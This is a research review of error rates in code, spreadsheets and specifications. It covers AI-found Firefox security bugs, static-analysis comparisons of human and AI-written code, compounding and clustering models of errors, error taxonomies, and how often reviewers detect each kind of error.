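Thomas mentions that a contractor reviewing the Chinook helicopter's engine-control software in 1993 found 486 anomalies in the first 18 percent of the code and then stopped. Dividing 486 by the size of the whole program, rather than the part reviewed, gives an anomaly density less than a fifth as high. Thomas also recalls a study of IBM mainframes in which many defects appeared only once in tens of thousands of hours of use. Such defects can go uncounted for the whole life of a product.

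The density of known defects in a program usually rises as people keep using it. Shah followed Lucene, an open-source search library, through 24 releases. It had 1.0 known defects per thousand lines in January 2008 and 10.8 in October 2012. New code brought some of the new defects, since the library more than doubled in size, but much of the rise in density probably came from people finding defects that were already there.

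Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs in its Firefox web browser in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, with finding 271 of the 423, all fixed in one release. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outside researchers reported another 41 of the 423. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Claude Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third by other means. In total, AI models found roughly four fifths of the month's bugs.

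Some of the confirmed bugs were very old. One, in the code that handles a type of caption on web forms, was 15 years old, and another, in a component that transforms documents, was 20. A third, which involved tables with more than 65,535 rows, had escaped years of automated testing with random inputs. Mozilla had tried earlier models, such as GPT-4, but gave up because they raised too many false alarms. The new system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards those it cannot reproduce.

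The 423 bugs can't be turned into a density because Mozilla gives no line count for the code that the models searched. The search also concentrated on selected files and functions, and it looked only for security bugs. Still, Mozilla fixed 14 to 21 times as many security bugs in April as in an ordinary month of the previous year, in a browser that was mostly the same code. Any density calculated from bug reports would have jumped accordingly, because Mozilla had become better at finding bugs that were already there. Other densities for released code, nearly all of which predate such models, could be too low for the same reason, though nobody knows by how much.

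### Code written by AI models

AI models now write a good deal of new code, and researchers have begun to compare it with code written by people. Most of these researchers use static analysers, programs that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it and raise an alert for each match. An alert is not a confirmed defect. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) counts as a "defect" anything that breaks one of several hundred rules about correctness, logic, performance or design, including rules against overly complicated functions.

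*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, covers 787,562 functions from open-source projects. Three AI models each wrote their own version of every function from the human programmer's description. The table gives the share of functions with at least one alert, followed by the approximate number of alerts per thousand lines, calculated from the alert totals and average function length.

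| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 55%; 120 | 39%; 95 | 61%; 200 | 62%; 280 |
| Java | 34%; 65 | 35%; 81 | 70%; 140 | 27%; 81 |
| C | 46%; 30 | 42%; 47 | 49%; 140 | 46%; 68 |

The result depends on whether alerts are measured per function or per line. Qwen2.5-Coder had the smallest share of flagged functions in Java, but more alerts per line than the human programmers, because its functions were about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are short partly because they leave out error handling and unusual cases. The analysers would miss these omissions, because missing code triggers no alert.

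The choice of rules matters just as much. Nearly half of the alerts on human Python code came from one rule, which forbids using parts of an object that its author has marked as internal. Experienced programmers often do this on purpose. Without that rule, human Python code falls from about 120 to 62 alerts per thousand lines, while the OpenAI model's code falls only from 95 to about 92, so the human code then has fewer alerts than the model's.

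The models in this comparison are also old. The OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current systems. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier code for them had triggered many alerts. The analysers flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these figures cannot serve as base rates for ordinary work.

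Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked instead at AI-generated code that developers had accepted into their projects. They searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece of AI code with human code of similar length from the same project, written before AI code first appeared there. The AI code had 10.04 alerts per thousand lines and the human code had 13.56. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code. About half of all the alerts concerned unused or ineffective code, which is often harmless.

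Developers had reviewed and often edited this code, so the study is a fairer test of AI-assisted programming in practice but a weaker test of the models themselves. It also covers only developers who openly credit an AI tool. Mao and colleagues also found that files with AI code needed more changes over the following 90 days and took longer to stabilise, which could mean that more defects remained. But the researchers chose the human code from periods when each project was stable, so some of the difference may reflect how active the project was at the time.

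## How do small error rates add up over a whole artifact?

Suppose an author gets each element of an artifact wrong with probability *p*, and so gets it right with probability 1 − *p*. If errors are independent, meaning that an error in one element makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all *n* elements right is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

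`1 − (1 − p)^n`

The expected number of errors is *np*, which is an average over many artifacts. Unlike the first formula, it holds whether or not errors are independent. The table gives the chance of at least one error and then the expected number.

| Error rate per element | 10 elements | 100 elements | 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0%; 0.01 | 9.5%; 0.1 | 63%; 1 |
| 1% | 9.6%; 0.1 | 63%; 1 | over 99.9%; 10 |
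| 2% | 18%; 0.2 | 87%; 2 | over 99.9%; 20 |
| 5% | 40%; 0.5 | 99.4%; 5 | over 99.9%; 50 |

The product *np* is close to the chance of at least one error only when it is small. At 1 percent and ten elements it gives 10 percent, against a true figure of 9.6. At 5 percent and ten elements it gives 50 percent instead of 40, and at 2 percent and 100 elements it gives 200 percent, which can't be a probability. Even when the expected number of errors is one, an author has a 37 percent chance of making none, because some artifacts will have more than one.

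Panko and Ordway multiply an error rate of 5.2 percent by the number of formulas to argue that most large spreadsheets contain dozens or even hundreds of errors. Multiplying is the right way to estimate a count, but the rate comes mostly from counts of original formulas, and they apply it to thousands of formula cells. Most of those cells are copies, so their estimate is probably much too high.

Panko gives another expression, C^N, for the probability that a spreadsheet contains an error, and calls C the error rate. C has to be the accuracy, and C^N is then the chance that everything is right. If C were the error rate, a spreadsheet of ten formulas with a 5 percent error rate would have less than one chance in a trillion of containing an error. His table of probabilities correctly subtracts C^N from 1. He adds that many people, told that 5 percent of formulas are wrong, put the chance of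 an error in the whole spreadsheet at 15 or 20 percent, which would be about right for three or four formulas.

### How accurate an author would have to be

The formula also works backwards. To have a chance *c* of getting all *n* elements right, an author needs an error rate of:

`p = 1 − c^(1/n)`

To have a 95 percent chance of getting 100 elements all correct, an author needs an error rate of 0.051 percent per element, or one error in about 1,950 elements. For 1,000 elements, the rate must be ten times lower. At 2 percent, the rough rate for original spreadsheet formulas, an author can write only two elements and still be 95 percent sure that both are right. By 34 elements, the chance that all are right is about even.

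Cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.051 percent means removing 97.4 percent of the errors. According to Panko, a team inspecting a program typically finds 60 to 80 percent of its errors. At 80 percent, this takes three inspections, since two leave an error rate of 0.08 percent. At 60 percent, it takes four. Both counts are optimistic, because later inspections usually find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

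In 2000 Panko wrote that most large spreadsheets will contain errors unless developers make only about one error per 10,000 cells. That rate is roughly right for spreadsheets like those in a survey he cites, in which 72 developers' spreadsheets averaged 6,000 cells. Half of spreadsheets that size would be free of errors if developers made one error per 8,700 cells.

### Which elements to count

The calculations so far depend on the choice of *n*. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (Bregar, 2008) applies the formula to a single result at the end of a chain of cells, so *n* is the number of cells in the chain. Panko likewise assumes that an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet will make the final result wrong. Powell and colleagues expected to find a few key results in each spreadsheet they audited, but many had hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else. An error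 in such a spreadsheet may leave most results unaffected, so the chance that a particular result is wrong can be much lower than the chance that the spreadsheet contains an error. In a specification whose clauses must all hold together, *n* includes every clause.

Bregar's main concern is that elements differ in difficulty. He compares a five-cell and a nine-cell layout of the same calculation. If each cell has a 2 percent chance of error, the short layout has a 10 percent chance of containing an error and the long one 17 percent. But the short layout puts most of the calculation into one formula with six cell references and three levels of nesting. If that formula alone has an error rate of 9.6 percent, the two layouts are equally risky. Splitting a long clause into several short ones involves the same trade-off, and a fixed error rate per clause would always make the long clause look safer.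 Bregar proposes adjusting the rate for complexity, but he had not validated his measures of complexity.

Copied elements are a more serious problem because a copy is wrong whenever its original is. If 100 original formulas each fill 12 cells, and each original has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, then on average two originals and 24 cells will be wrong. The chance of at least one error is 87 percent, the same as for 100 formulas without copies. Treating all 1,200 cells as independent would wrongly make an error seem practically certain.

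Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, lists six spreadsheets she had reviewed, with between 3,245 and 144,378 formula cells but only 37 to 351 unique formulas. Each unique formula filled 20 to 508 cells on average, depending on the spreadsheet. Assuming that 1 percent of unique formulas are wrong, she puts the chance of at least one error at 31 percent for the spreadsheet with 37 formulas and between 81 and 97 percent for the others. With a 1 percent error rate per formula cell instead, all six would almost certainly contain an error. Pryor found her predictions difficult to test because most spreadsheets have no specification to check them against and are too hard to audit.

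*n* should therefore be the number of separate decisions. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) similarly counts each error once, however many copies repeat it. By the same reasoning, a misconception that an author repeats in a dozen clauses is one wrong decision. Panko points out that copying can also introduce errors, especially when the formula changes in complicated ways from cell to cell. If an author copies each of the 100 formulas once and makes a mistake in 0.5 percent of the copies, the chance of at least one error rises from 87 to 92 percent.

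### Are errors independent?

Powell and colleagues audited 25 spreadsheets with the developers' help and counted the errors in each, which allows a test of independence. They found 117 errors, an average of 4.68 per spreadsheet. If errors are rare, independent and equally likely in every spreadsheet, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no errors is e^(−4.68), or 0.9 percent. Probably none of the 25 would then be free of errors. Nine were, or 36 percent, and the probability of that under these assumptions is about one in a trillion.

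The negative binomial distribution drops the assumption that every spreadsheet is alike. Each spreadsheet has its own expected number of errors, which varies around the overall average μ, and errors are independent only within a spreadsheet. A second parameter, *k*, describes how even the spreadsheets are. A large *k* makes them nearly identical and brings back the Poisson distribution, while a small *k* means that a few spreadsheets have most of the errors. The chance of no errors is:

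`P(0) = (1 + μ/k)^(−k)`

With μ = 4.68, a *k* of 0.4 gives 36 percent. It also fits the rest of the counts well, although only the share without errors went into choosing it:

| Errors in the spreadsheet | Actual spreadsheets | Poisson | Negative binomial, *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 to 10 | 5 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
| More than 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |

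Other ways to fit the distribution give somewhat lower values. Maximum likelihood, which uses all 25 counts, gives 0.36, and matching the variance of the counts gives 0.26. With so few spreadsheets, any value from about 0.2 to 0.7 is plausible.

A good fit shows that the spreadsheets differed but doesn't show why. One obvious reason is size, since the files ranged from 45 to 7,450 kilobytes, and a larger spreadsheet will have more errors even if every formula is equally risky. The published results don't give the size of each spreadsheet, so we can't remove this effect.

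The organisation clearly mattered too. Five of the nine error-free spreadsheets came from the small consulting company. The other consulting company's five spreadsheets had 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 errors, which is more even than chance would usually produce. But the college's had 44, 22, 4, 0 and 0, so knowing the organisation does not always help much in predicting a spreadsheet's error count. Excluding the small consulting company, 4 of the other 20 spreadsheets had no errors, whereas the Poisson distribution predicts fewer than 0.1.

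Experiments remove most of these differences, because everyone works on the same problem. Panko's list of experiments gives the cell error rate and the share of spreadsheets with errors, and he says most of the spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells. If errors are independent, the share with errors should be close to the formula's result for that range.

| Task, with people working alone | Cell error rate | Predicted for 25 cells | Predicted for 50 cells | Actual share with errors |
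|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income forecast, harder version | 5.6% | 76% | 94% | 79% |
| Income forecast, easier version | 4.6% | 69% | 91% | 86% |
| Wall task, undergraduates | 2.2% | 43% | 67% | 35% |
| Wall task, experienced MBA students | 1.1% | 24% | 42% | 24% |

Three of the four results are in or at the edge of the predicted range. The undergraduates on the wall task made errors in fewer spreadsheets than predicted, possibly because some of them made several errors each or because their spreadsheets had fewer than 25 cells. Either way, their errors clustered far less than those in the 25 audited spreadsheets, so much of the clustering in the field probably comes from differences in size, difficulty and working practice. However, students on the same course may also be more alike than developers in different organisations.

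Variation in difficulty within an artifact very slightly lowers its chance of being correct, while variation between artifacts raises the average chance. Suppose an artifact has 100 elements, half with an error rate of 1 percent and half with 3 percent. The chance that the whole artifact is correct is 13 percent, almost exactly what it would be if every element had a rate of 2 percent. Now suppose instead that every element has a rate of 1 percent in one artifact and 3 percent in another. Their chances of being correct are 37 and 5 percent, for an average of 21. Gathering the difficult elements in one artifact leaves the expected number of errors unchanged but makes more artifacts error-free on average. This difference in rates is realistic, since Panko and Ordway cite two studies in which difficult programs had at least twice the fault rate of simple ones.

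### What clustering does to predictions

If artifacts vary as much as the 25 spreadsheets did, the formula for independent errors is much too pessimistic about large artifacts. When the average is two errors per artifact, that formula gives about an 87 percent chance that an artifact contains at least one, while the negative binomial with *k* = 0.4 gives 51 percent. When the average is ten, the figures are over 99.9 percent and 73 percent. The negative binomial figures are probably too low for artifacts of a known size, because some of the variation behind *k* = 0.4 comes from differences in size. For a specification of, say, 100 clauses by an unknown author, the true chance is likely to be between the two formulas' figures.

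Clustering also makes it unreliable to infer the average number of errors from the share of spreadsheets that are error-free. Since 36 percent of the spreadsheets had no errors, assuming independence would give an average of about one error per spreadsheet, but the actual average was more than four times as high. Panko says his compounding curve is consistent with audits of real spreadsheets, which found errors in 94 percent of them. But many combinations of error rate, size and clustering would give a figure that high, so the agreement is weak evidence that errors are independent.

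How unevenly errors fall hardly changes the accuracy an author needs. With *k* = 0.4, a 95 percent chance that 100 elements are all correct requires an average error rate of 0.055 percent, instead of 0.051 percent. The difference is small because, when errors are this rare, few artifacts would have more than one.

### Errors that matter

Some errors are harmless. If a share *q* of errors matters, and whether an error matters does not depend on where it is, *pq* takes the place of *p*. The chance of at least one error that matters is then:

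`1 − (1 − pq)^n`

The value of *q* depends on which errors one counts. In the table below, the first row covers all errors, the next three shares come from Powell and colleagues' audit, and the last two come from software inspections that Panko and Ordway report. The right-hand column assumes 100 elements, a 2 percent error rate and independent errors.

| Which errors count | Share of all errors (*q*) | Chance of at least one |
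|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100% | 87% |
| Changed a number | 60% | 70% |
| Changed it by 10 percent or more | 16% | 28% |
| Changed it by more than 100 percent | 3% | 7% |
| "Major" in software inspections, highest share | 42% | 57% |
| "Major" in software inspections, lowest share | 13% | 23% |

The 16 percent could be as high as 20 percent, because four errors affected cells that started at zero, for which a percentage change is undefined. The two "major" shares differ so much partly because inspectors define "major" differently.

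Auditors told Panko that about 5 percent of spreadsheets had very serious errors, which implies a much lower *q*. For a spreadsheet with 100 original formulas, 5 percent corresponds to a *pq* of 0.051 percent. If 2 percent of the formulas are wrong, only about one error in 39 is that serious.

Of the 25 spreadsheets, 14 had no error that changed a number, which provides a check on the adjustment. With the average reduced from 4.68 to 2.8, the Poisson distribution predicts between one and two such spreadsheets, and the negative binomial with *k* = 0.4 predicts about 11. The gap between 11 and 14 could be chance, or it could mean that harmless errors cluster. The second consulting company had errors in all five of its spreadsheets, but three of those spreadsheets had only harmless errors.

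*p* and *q* should come from the same stage of work. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch more closely for errors that affect key results than for other errors. If so, harmless errors make up a larger share of the errors in a finished spreadsheet than in a first draft. Combining a first draft's error rate with a finished spreadsheet's *q* would make the draft look safer than it is.

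### Estimating the error rate during a review

Because errors cluster, a reviewer can use the number found in the first part of an artifact to help predict the number in the rest. Suppose a reviewer initially expects 2.34 errors in each half of a spreadsheet, half the average for the 25 spreadsheets. With *k* = 0.4, the reviewer should expect 0.3 errors in the second half after finding none in the first, and 4.6 after finding five. If errors were independent with a known rate, the reviewer would expect 2.34 in the second half regardless of how many were in the first. These estimates assume that the two halves are equally difficult and that the reviewer finds every error.

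Bradley and McDaid developed a method of this kind for auditors who cannot read a whole spreadsheet. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a belief about the error rate and revises it as evidence comes in. The auditor expresses the initial belief as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible error rates, whose two parameters act as counts of wrong and correct cells from earlier checks. Parameters of 2 and 8 are equivalent to having already checked ten cells and found two wrong, which gives an expected error rate of 20 percent. If the auditor then checks 20 cells and finds two errors, the parameters become 4 and 26 and the expected rate falls to 13 percent. The starting belief is very vague, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Bradley and McDaid give the standard deviation as 0.0146, but that is the variance.

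They tried the method on three spreadsheets that a college used for research finances, starting each time from parameters of 5 and 95, which mean an expected error rate of 5 percent. To avoid the problem of copies, they counted each block of adjacent identical formulas as one element. In one spreadsheet, after about 100 elements, the method gave a more than 95 percent chance that the remaining error rate was below 5 percent, and they concluded that checking could stop soon after. In another, the chance was only 20 percent at the end. Even the first result is a weak guarantee, because with a remaining error rate of 4 percent, 100 unchecked formulas would still have a 98 percent chance of containing at least one error.

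The starting belief strongly affects the result. When error rates are low, the first parameter plays nearly the same role as *k*, so setting it to 5 means assuming that spreadsheets are much more alike than the 25 audited ones were. An auditor who expected 5 percent but allowed for as much variation as those 25 showed would start with parameters of 0.4 and 7.6. After 20 correct formulas, this auditor's estimate would fall to 1.4 percent, while Bradley and McDaid's would still be 4.2 percent. If two of the 20 formulas were wrong instead, the estimates would be 8.6 and 5.8 percent. A sensible choice is probably between the two, again because of size.

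Bradley and McDaid's model makes three assumptions: auditors find every error in the cells they check, nothing is missing from the spreadsheet, and errors in different formulas are independent once the error rate is fixed. They doubt the last one, since errors may occur together in neighbouring formulas or formulas that use similar functions, and they suggest checking formulas at random rather than in order. The first assumption is easier to correct for, by dividing the error rate by the share of errors that auditors usually find. This doesn't work for omissions, because they leave no formula to check.

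## What kinds of mistakes do people make, and which are hardest to notice?

Error rates don't distinguish between kinds of errors, but the errors left after checking are a different mix from the ones people make. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* describes a study in which the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving statistics problems and recorded 327 errors. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a miscalculation, and the students caught 83 percent of these as they worked. Only 9 percent of the errors were skipped steps, but the students noticed none of them. Skipped steps and execution errors each accounted for 29 percent of the errors left in the final answers.

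### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

In 1996 Panko and his colleague Richard Halverson adapted Allwood's categories to spreadsheets. They set aside qualitative errors, such as typing a number into a formula where a cell reference belongs, which do no harm at first but make later errors more likely. They divided the rest, which make a final result wrong, into three types. The examples here come from an imaginary income forecast:

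| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A typing or pointing error | The formula for second-year revenue points to the first-year price |
| Logic | A wrong formula, from a wrong method or a wrong way of expressing it | The formula charges tax on revenue instead of profit |
| Omission | Something required is missing | The forecast has no line for rent |

The psychologist James Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) classifies errors by how the person went wrong. A mistake is a wrong plan, even if the person carries it out well, such as calculating a company's tax in the belief that companies pay tax on revenue. In a slip or a lapse, the plan is good but the person fails to carry it out correctly. A slip is a wrong movement, such as typing 520 for 250. A lapse is usually a failure of memory, such as reading the second-year labour cost and then entering the first-year figure.

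The two classifications don't correspond exactly. A missing rent line is a lapse if the author forgot to include rent, but a mistake if the author thought the company owned its building.

Panko revised his scheme in 2008 to use Reason's categories, because "mechanical" had covered both slips and lapses. In income forecasts by 82 people, 41 percent of errors were mechanical, 28 percent were logic errors and 21 percent were omissions. Under the revised scheme, the mechanical errors split into slips (19 percent of all errors) and lapses (22 percent). Many of the lapses occurred when people had to take in two years of unit costs for both labour and materials. The distinction matters for checking because a misremembered cost looks like any other number, while a formula that points to the wrong cell may look odd on the sheet.

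The shares vary a great deal from one experiment to another. Panko gives figures for two of them:

| Experiment | Logic | Mechanical | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko and Halverson, 2001 | 45% | 23% | 31% |
| Panko and Sprague, 1998 (wall task) | 44% | 3% | 53% |

The 53 percent comes largely from the wording of the wall task, which split the labour into three numbers. Each wall took two people three days, at eight hours a day, so one wall took 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Almost all the omissions came from people who left out one of these numbers. Forgetting the crew size, for example, gives 24 hours, which looks just as reasonable. Panko attributes these errors to overloaded memory, which makes them lapses in Reason's terms. A task that gave the total hours directly would probably have produced far fewer omissions.

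Omissions are common on other tasks too. In an early experiment by Brown and Gould, 63 percent of spreadsheets had errors, or 44 percent if omissions were not counted. So omissions were the only errors in about three in ten of the faulty spreadsheets. The difficulty of the task also seems to affect which kinds of errors people make. *Applying an Error Taxonomy to Examine Inexperienced Spreadsheet Users’ Planning and Execution* found that trainees made more execution errors than planning errors on easy tasks, though there were only 11 trainees.

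### What an auditor can see

Powell and colleagues object that these categories describe causes, which an auditor cannot observe. A wrong financial formula might come from a typing error, ignorance of the financial theory, a misunderstanding of the spreadsheet function, or a forgotten factor. The formula could look the same in each case. Specifications have the same problem. A reviewer who finds a formula without its "always" cannot tell whether the author forgot the word or thought it unnecessary.

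Panko and Halverson tested whether people could apply their categories consistently. Two researchers independently classified 209 errors and disagreed about only three. In all three cases, a different person had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher called this a logic error and the other a mechanical one, and they settled on mechanical. The few disagreements show that the two researchers read the spreadsheets in the same way, but not that they were right about the causes. Brown and Gould had better evidence, because they filmed people at work and recorded their keystrokes. Of the 15 errors they saw that led to wrong numbers, 11 were in formulas, three were typing errors and one was a rounding error.

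Powell and colleagues instead defined six types that an auditor can recognise from the spreadsheet alone. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, report how many of each their auditors found in 50 spreadsheets, and how many of these the automated tests in two commercial tools had picked up:

| Type | What the auditor sees | Errors | Found by automated tests |
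|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | A number typed into a formula | 182 | 62 |
| Reference | A formula that refers to the wrong cell | 159 | 91 |
| Logic | A formula that uses the wrong logic | 106 | 24 |
| Copy/paste | A formula spoiled by careless copying | 17 | 5 |
| Omission | A formula with a factor missing | 13 | 0 |
| Data input | Wrong input data | 6 | 1 |

Hard-coding is mostly poor practice rather than error, but even without it, omissions are only 4 percent of the errors. This is consistent with the much larger shares in the experiments, because the definitions differ. Panko and Halverson count anything in the requirements that the spreadsheet lacks as an omission. The auditors of these 50 spreadsheets had no requirements and could not question the developers, so they could notice a missing factor only if the formula itself looked incomplete. In their later audit of 25 spreadsheets,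 Powell and colleagues defined an omission even more narrowly, as a formula that is wrong because one of its input cells is blank.

Many researchers classify software defects with Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Ram Chillarege and colleagues introduced. It records several facts about each defect, including its type, impact, source and trigger, meaning the activity that exposed it. A company can use the trigger to see which kinds of defect its inspections find and which turn up only in testing. Cotroneo and colleagues describe eight types. Assignment covers variables with wrong or missing values, algorithm covers faulty computation, interface covers errors in how parts of a program communicate, and checking covers poor validation or error handling. The others cover timing, the design of functions and classes, documentation, and the assembly of the finished program.

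Omission is not a separate type among the eight, but several of the types include omissions. In Cotroneo and colleagues' mapping, a network request without a time limit is a checking defect, and a function call without a required value is an interface defect. Software can find both because general rules require the time limit and the value. Such rules can't reveal that a company's spreadsheet leaves out rent, because no general rule specifies that a particular company pays it.

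### How often one reader finds each kind

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. According to Panko, a single reader finds about 60 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet on average, and 20 to 40 percent of those in program code. The figure for code is uncertain, since he and a co-author elsewhere put it at 40 to 60 percent. People generally find a smaller share of the errors in harder material. For instance, proofreaders catch 81 percent of simple spelling errors but 66 percent of more complex ones.

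The averages also hide large differences between errors. For a 2004 master's thesis, Warren Anderson seeded a spreadsheet with errors and asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average, to find them. He also ran 11 checking tools on it. Panko counts 14 seeded errors, but Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, list 15. People found 37 percent of them on average and the tools found 27 percent. Some of the results were:

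| Seeded error | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Error in a lookup function | 6% | 9% |
| Error in a counting function | 8% | 9% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Sum of values that should not be added | 17% | 0% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Addition instead of multiplication | 38% | 55% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Variable missing from a formula | 58% | 18% |

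Fewer than 10 percent of people found each of the first three errors. At least 10 percent but fewer than 60 percent found each of the others, and nobody found every error. People and tools had different strengths, which is a reason to use both.

Seeded errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because experimenters tend to choose errors that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko therefore had students inspect income forecasts that other students had built, with the builders' own errors left in. The inspectors found 56 percent of the 97 errors, close to the usual rate. They found 69 percent of execution errors but only 48 percent of planning errors, which are made before the builder begins to fill in the cell. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only 16 execution errors.

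The checking tools did far worse on natural errors. Five students, who knew where the errors were, ran Excel's error checker and a commercial tool on the same spreadsheets. Out of 970 opportunities to flag an error, they recorded five useful flags, or 0.5 percent. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that the tools did poorly because 84 percent of the errors were planning errors, which may leave nothing unusual on the sheet.

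Automated tests found more than a third of the known errors in the audit of 50 spreadsheets. This seems to conflict with Aurigemma and Panko's result, but the auditors may have missed some errors, whereas Aurigemma and Panko had the correct solution and knew of all 97. The auditors also ran the tools first, so the tools' total includes errors that a reader would have found as well. The same commercial tool missed 64 percent of the cells that the auditors eventually marked as wrong, and 90 percent of its warnings were false alarms.

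Adding readers helps less than one might expect. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students each looked for eight seeded errors and then met in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent. If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the readers had worked independently, three readers would have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95 percent. The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find. The groups only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

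*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment with a similar result for code. Individuals found 23 percent of seeded errors, and teams of three found 44 percent. The same calculation, which assumes that team members find errors independently, predicts 54 percent for the teams.

### Why people miss omissions

Most of the evidence suggests that people miss omissions more often than other errors. In Panko's 1999 experiment, the students found omissions much less often than other errors. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) found that detection depended on the type of error, its prominence and the reader's practice. Mechanical errors were the easiest to detect, followed by logic errors and then omissions. But the gap can be small. In the experiment where 70 people rechecked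 their own spreadsheets, they corrected 39 percent of their mechanical errors and 30 percent of their logic and omission errors.

Anderson's results don't fit this pattern, because the missing variable was the error people found most often. This is probably because the formula it was missing from was still there to read. A reader of a formula for total cost will ask what should go into it, and may see from the surrounding rows that something is missing. If the whole row is missing, nothing on the sheet prompts that question, so the reader needs a separate list of what should be there, from the written requirements or from knowledge of the business.

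Software that checks spreadsheets for errors also has difficulty detecting omissions. Panko gives the example of a developer who forgets one of a company's ten main costs. The developer has no reason to leave a blank row that the software could flag, though some supporters of checking tools have replied that there would be one.

The author often struggles to find an omission because it can come from misunderstanding the problem. Someone who leaves rent out of a forecast because they think the company owns its building will see nothing wrong when they reread it. Logic errors can be just as persistent. Panko and Halverson noticed that groups readily fixed errors that were obvious once pointed out, but often ignored a member who had correctly spotted an error that was harder to demonstrate. They called these "Cassandra errors", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

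### Three kinds of error in one clause

Suppose a safety specification requires a factory robot's arm to move at no more than 250 millimetres per second whenever the gate to its work area is open or a person is inside. In temporal logic, the clause is:

`always ((gate_open or person_inside) → arm_speed ≤ 250)`

A syntax checker tests whether a formula is well formed, so it would catch a missing bracket. A type checker also tests whether each operator has the right kind of value to work on, such as a number or a true-or-false value, and usually whether the author has declared every name. The table shows what they make of five wrong versions of the clause:

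| Kind of error | Change to the clause | Effect | Which checker catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | `arm_sped` for `arm_speed` | The name refers to nothing | Type checker, if it requires declarations |
| Mechanical | `gate_angle` for `gate_open` | A number stands where a true-or-false value belongs | Type checker |
| Mechanical | `belt_speed` for `arm_speed` | The clause limits the conveyor belt and not the arm | Neither |
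| Logic | `and` for `or` | The arm may move at full speed unless the gate is open and a person is inside | Neither |
| Omission | No `or person_inside` | The arm may move at full speed when a person is inside with the gate closed | Neither |

Aurigemma and Panko compare checking tools to a spelling checker, which catches "theb" typed for "then" but not "them". Similarly, a type checker misses a mistyped variable name if the result is another variable of the right type. If the author declared arm speeds and belt speeds as different types, the type checker would also reject `belt_speed` where an arm speed belongs.

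Model-checking the system might also expose the `belt_speed` version, because the check would fail if the belt ever ran faster than 250 millimetres per second with the gate open. The versions with the wrong operator and the missing condition are harder to catch this way, because both are looser than the intended clause, so a correct system satisfies them too.

A different kind of automatic check can sometimes find the missing condition. The commercial spreadsheet tool in the Dartmouth audits flags input values that no formula uses, and a similar test for specifications would flag `person_inside` if no clause mentioned it. The warning would not appear if some other clause used the variable, or if the author had never declared it because they had not considered that a person might be inside with the gate closed.

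## Do experience and domain knowledge lower the error rate?

Studies of "experience" often mix knowledge of the tool, knowledge of the subject, and years on the job. Powell and colleagues credit Dennis Galletta and his co-workers with first separating tool from subject in spreadsheet research. Entering the wrong cell reference in a depreciation function is a device error, a misuse of the tool, while misunderstanding depreciation itself is a domain error. In formal specification, a specialist in temporal logic may write formulas well but never consider that people sometimes stay in a factory robot's work area after the gate has closed. An engineer who has worked around the robot may know this.

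### Building a spreadsheet

The most useful comparisons gave the same task to undergraduates and to MBA students, some of whom had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets. *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996) used the harder income forecast, and Panko and Sprague used the wall task. The table includes only people who worked alone.

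| Task | Group | People | Cell error rate | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income forecast | Undergraduates | 42 | 5.6% | 79% |
| Income forecast | All MBA students | 49 | 1.0% | 57% |
| Income forecast | The experienced MBA students among them | 16 | 0.9% | 56% |
| Wall task | Undergraduates | 102 | 2.2% | 35% |
| Wall task | MBA students with little or no experience | 26 | 2.1% | 35% |
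| Wall task | Experienced MBA students | 17 | 1.1% | 24% |

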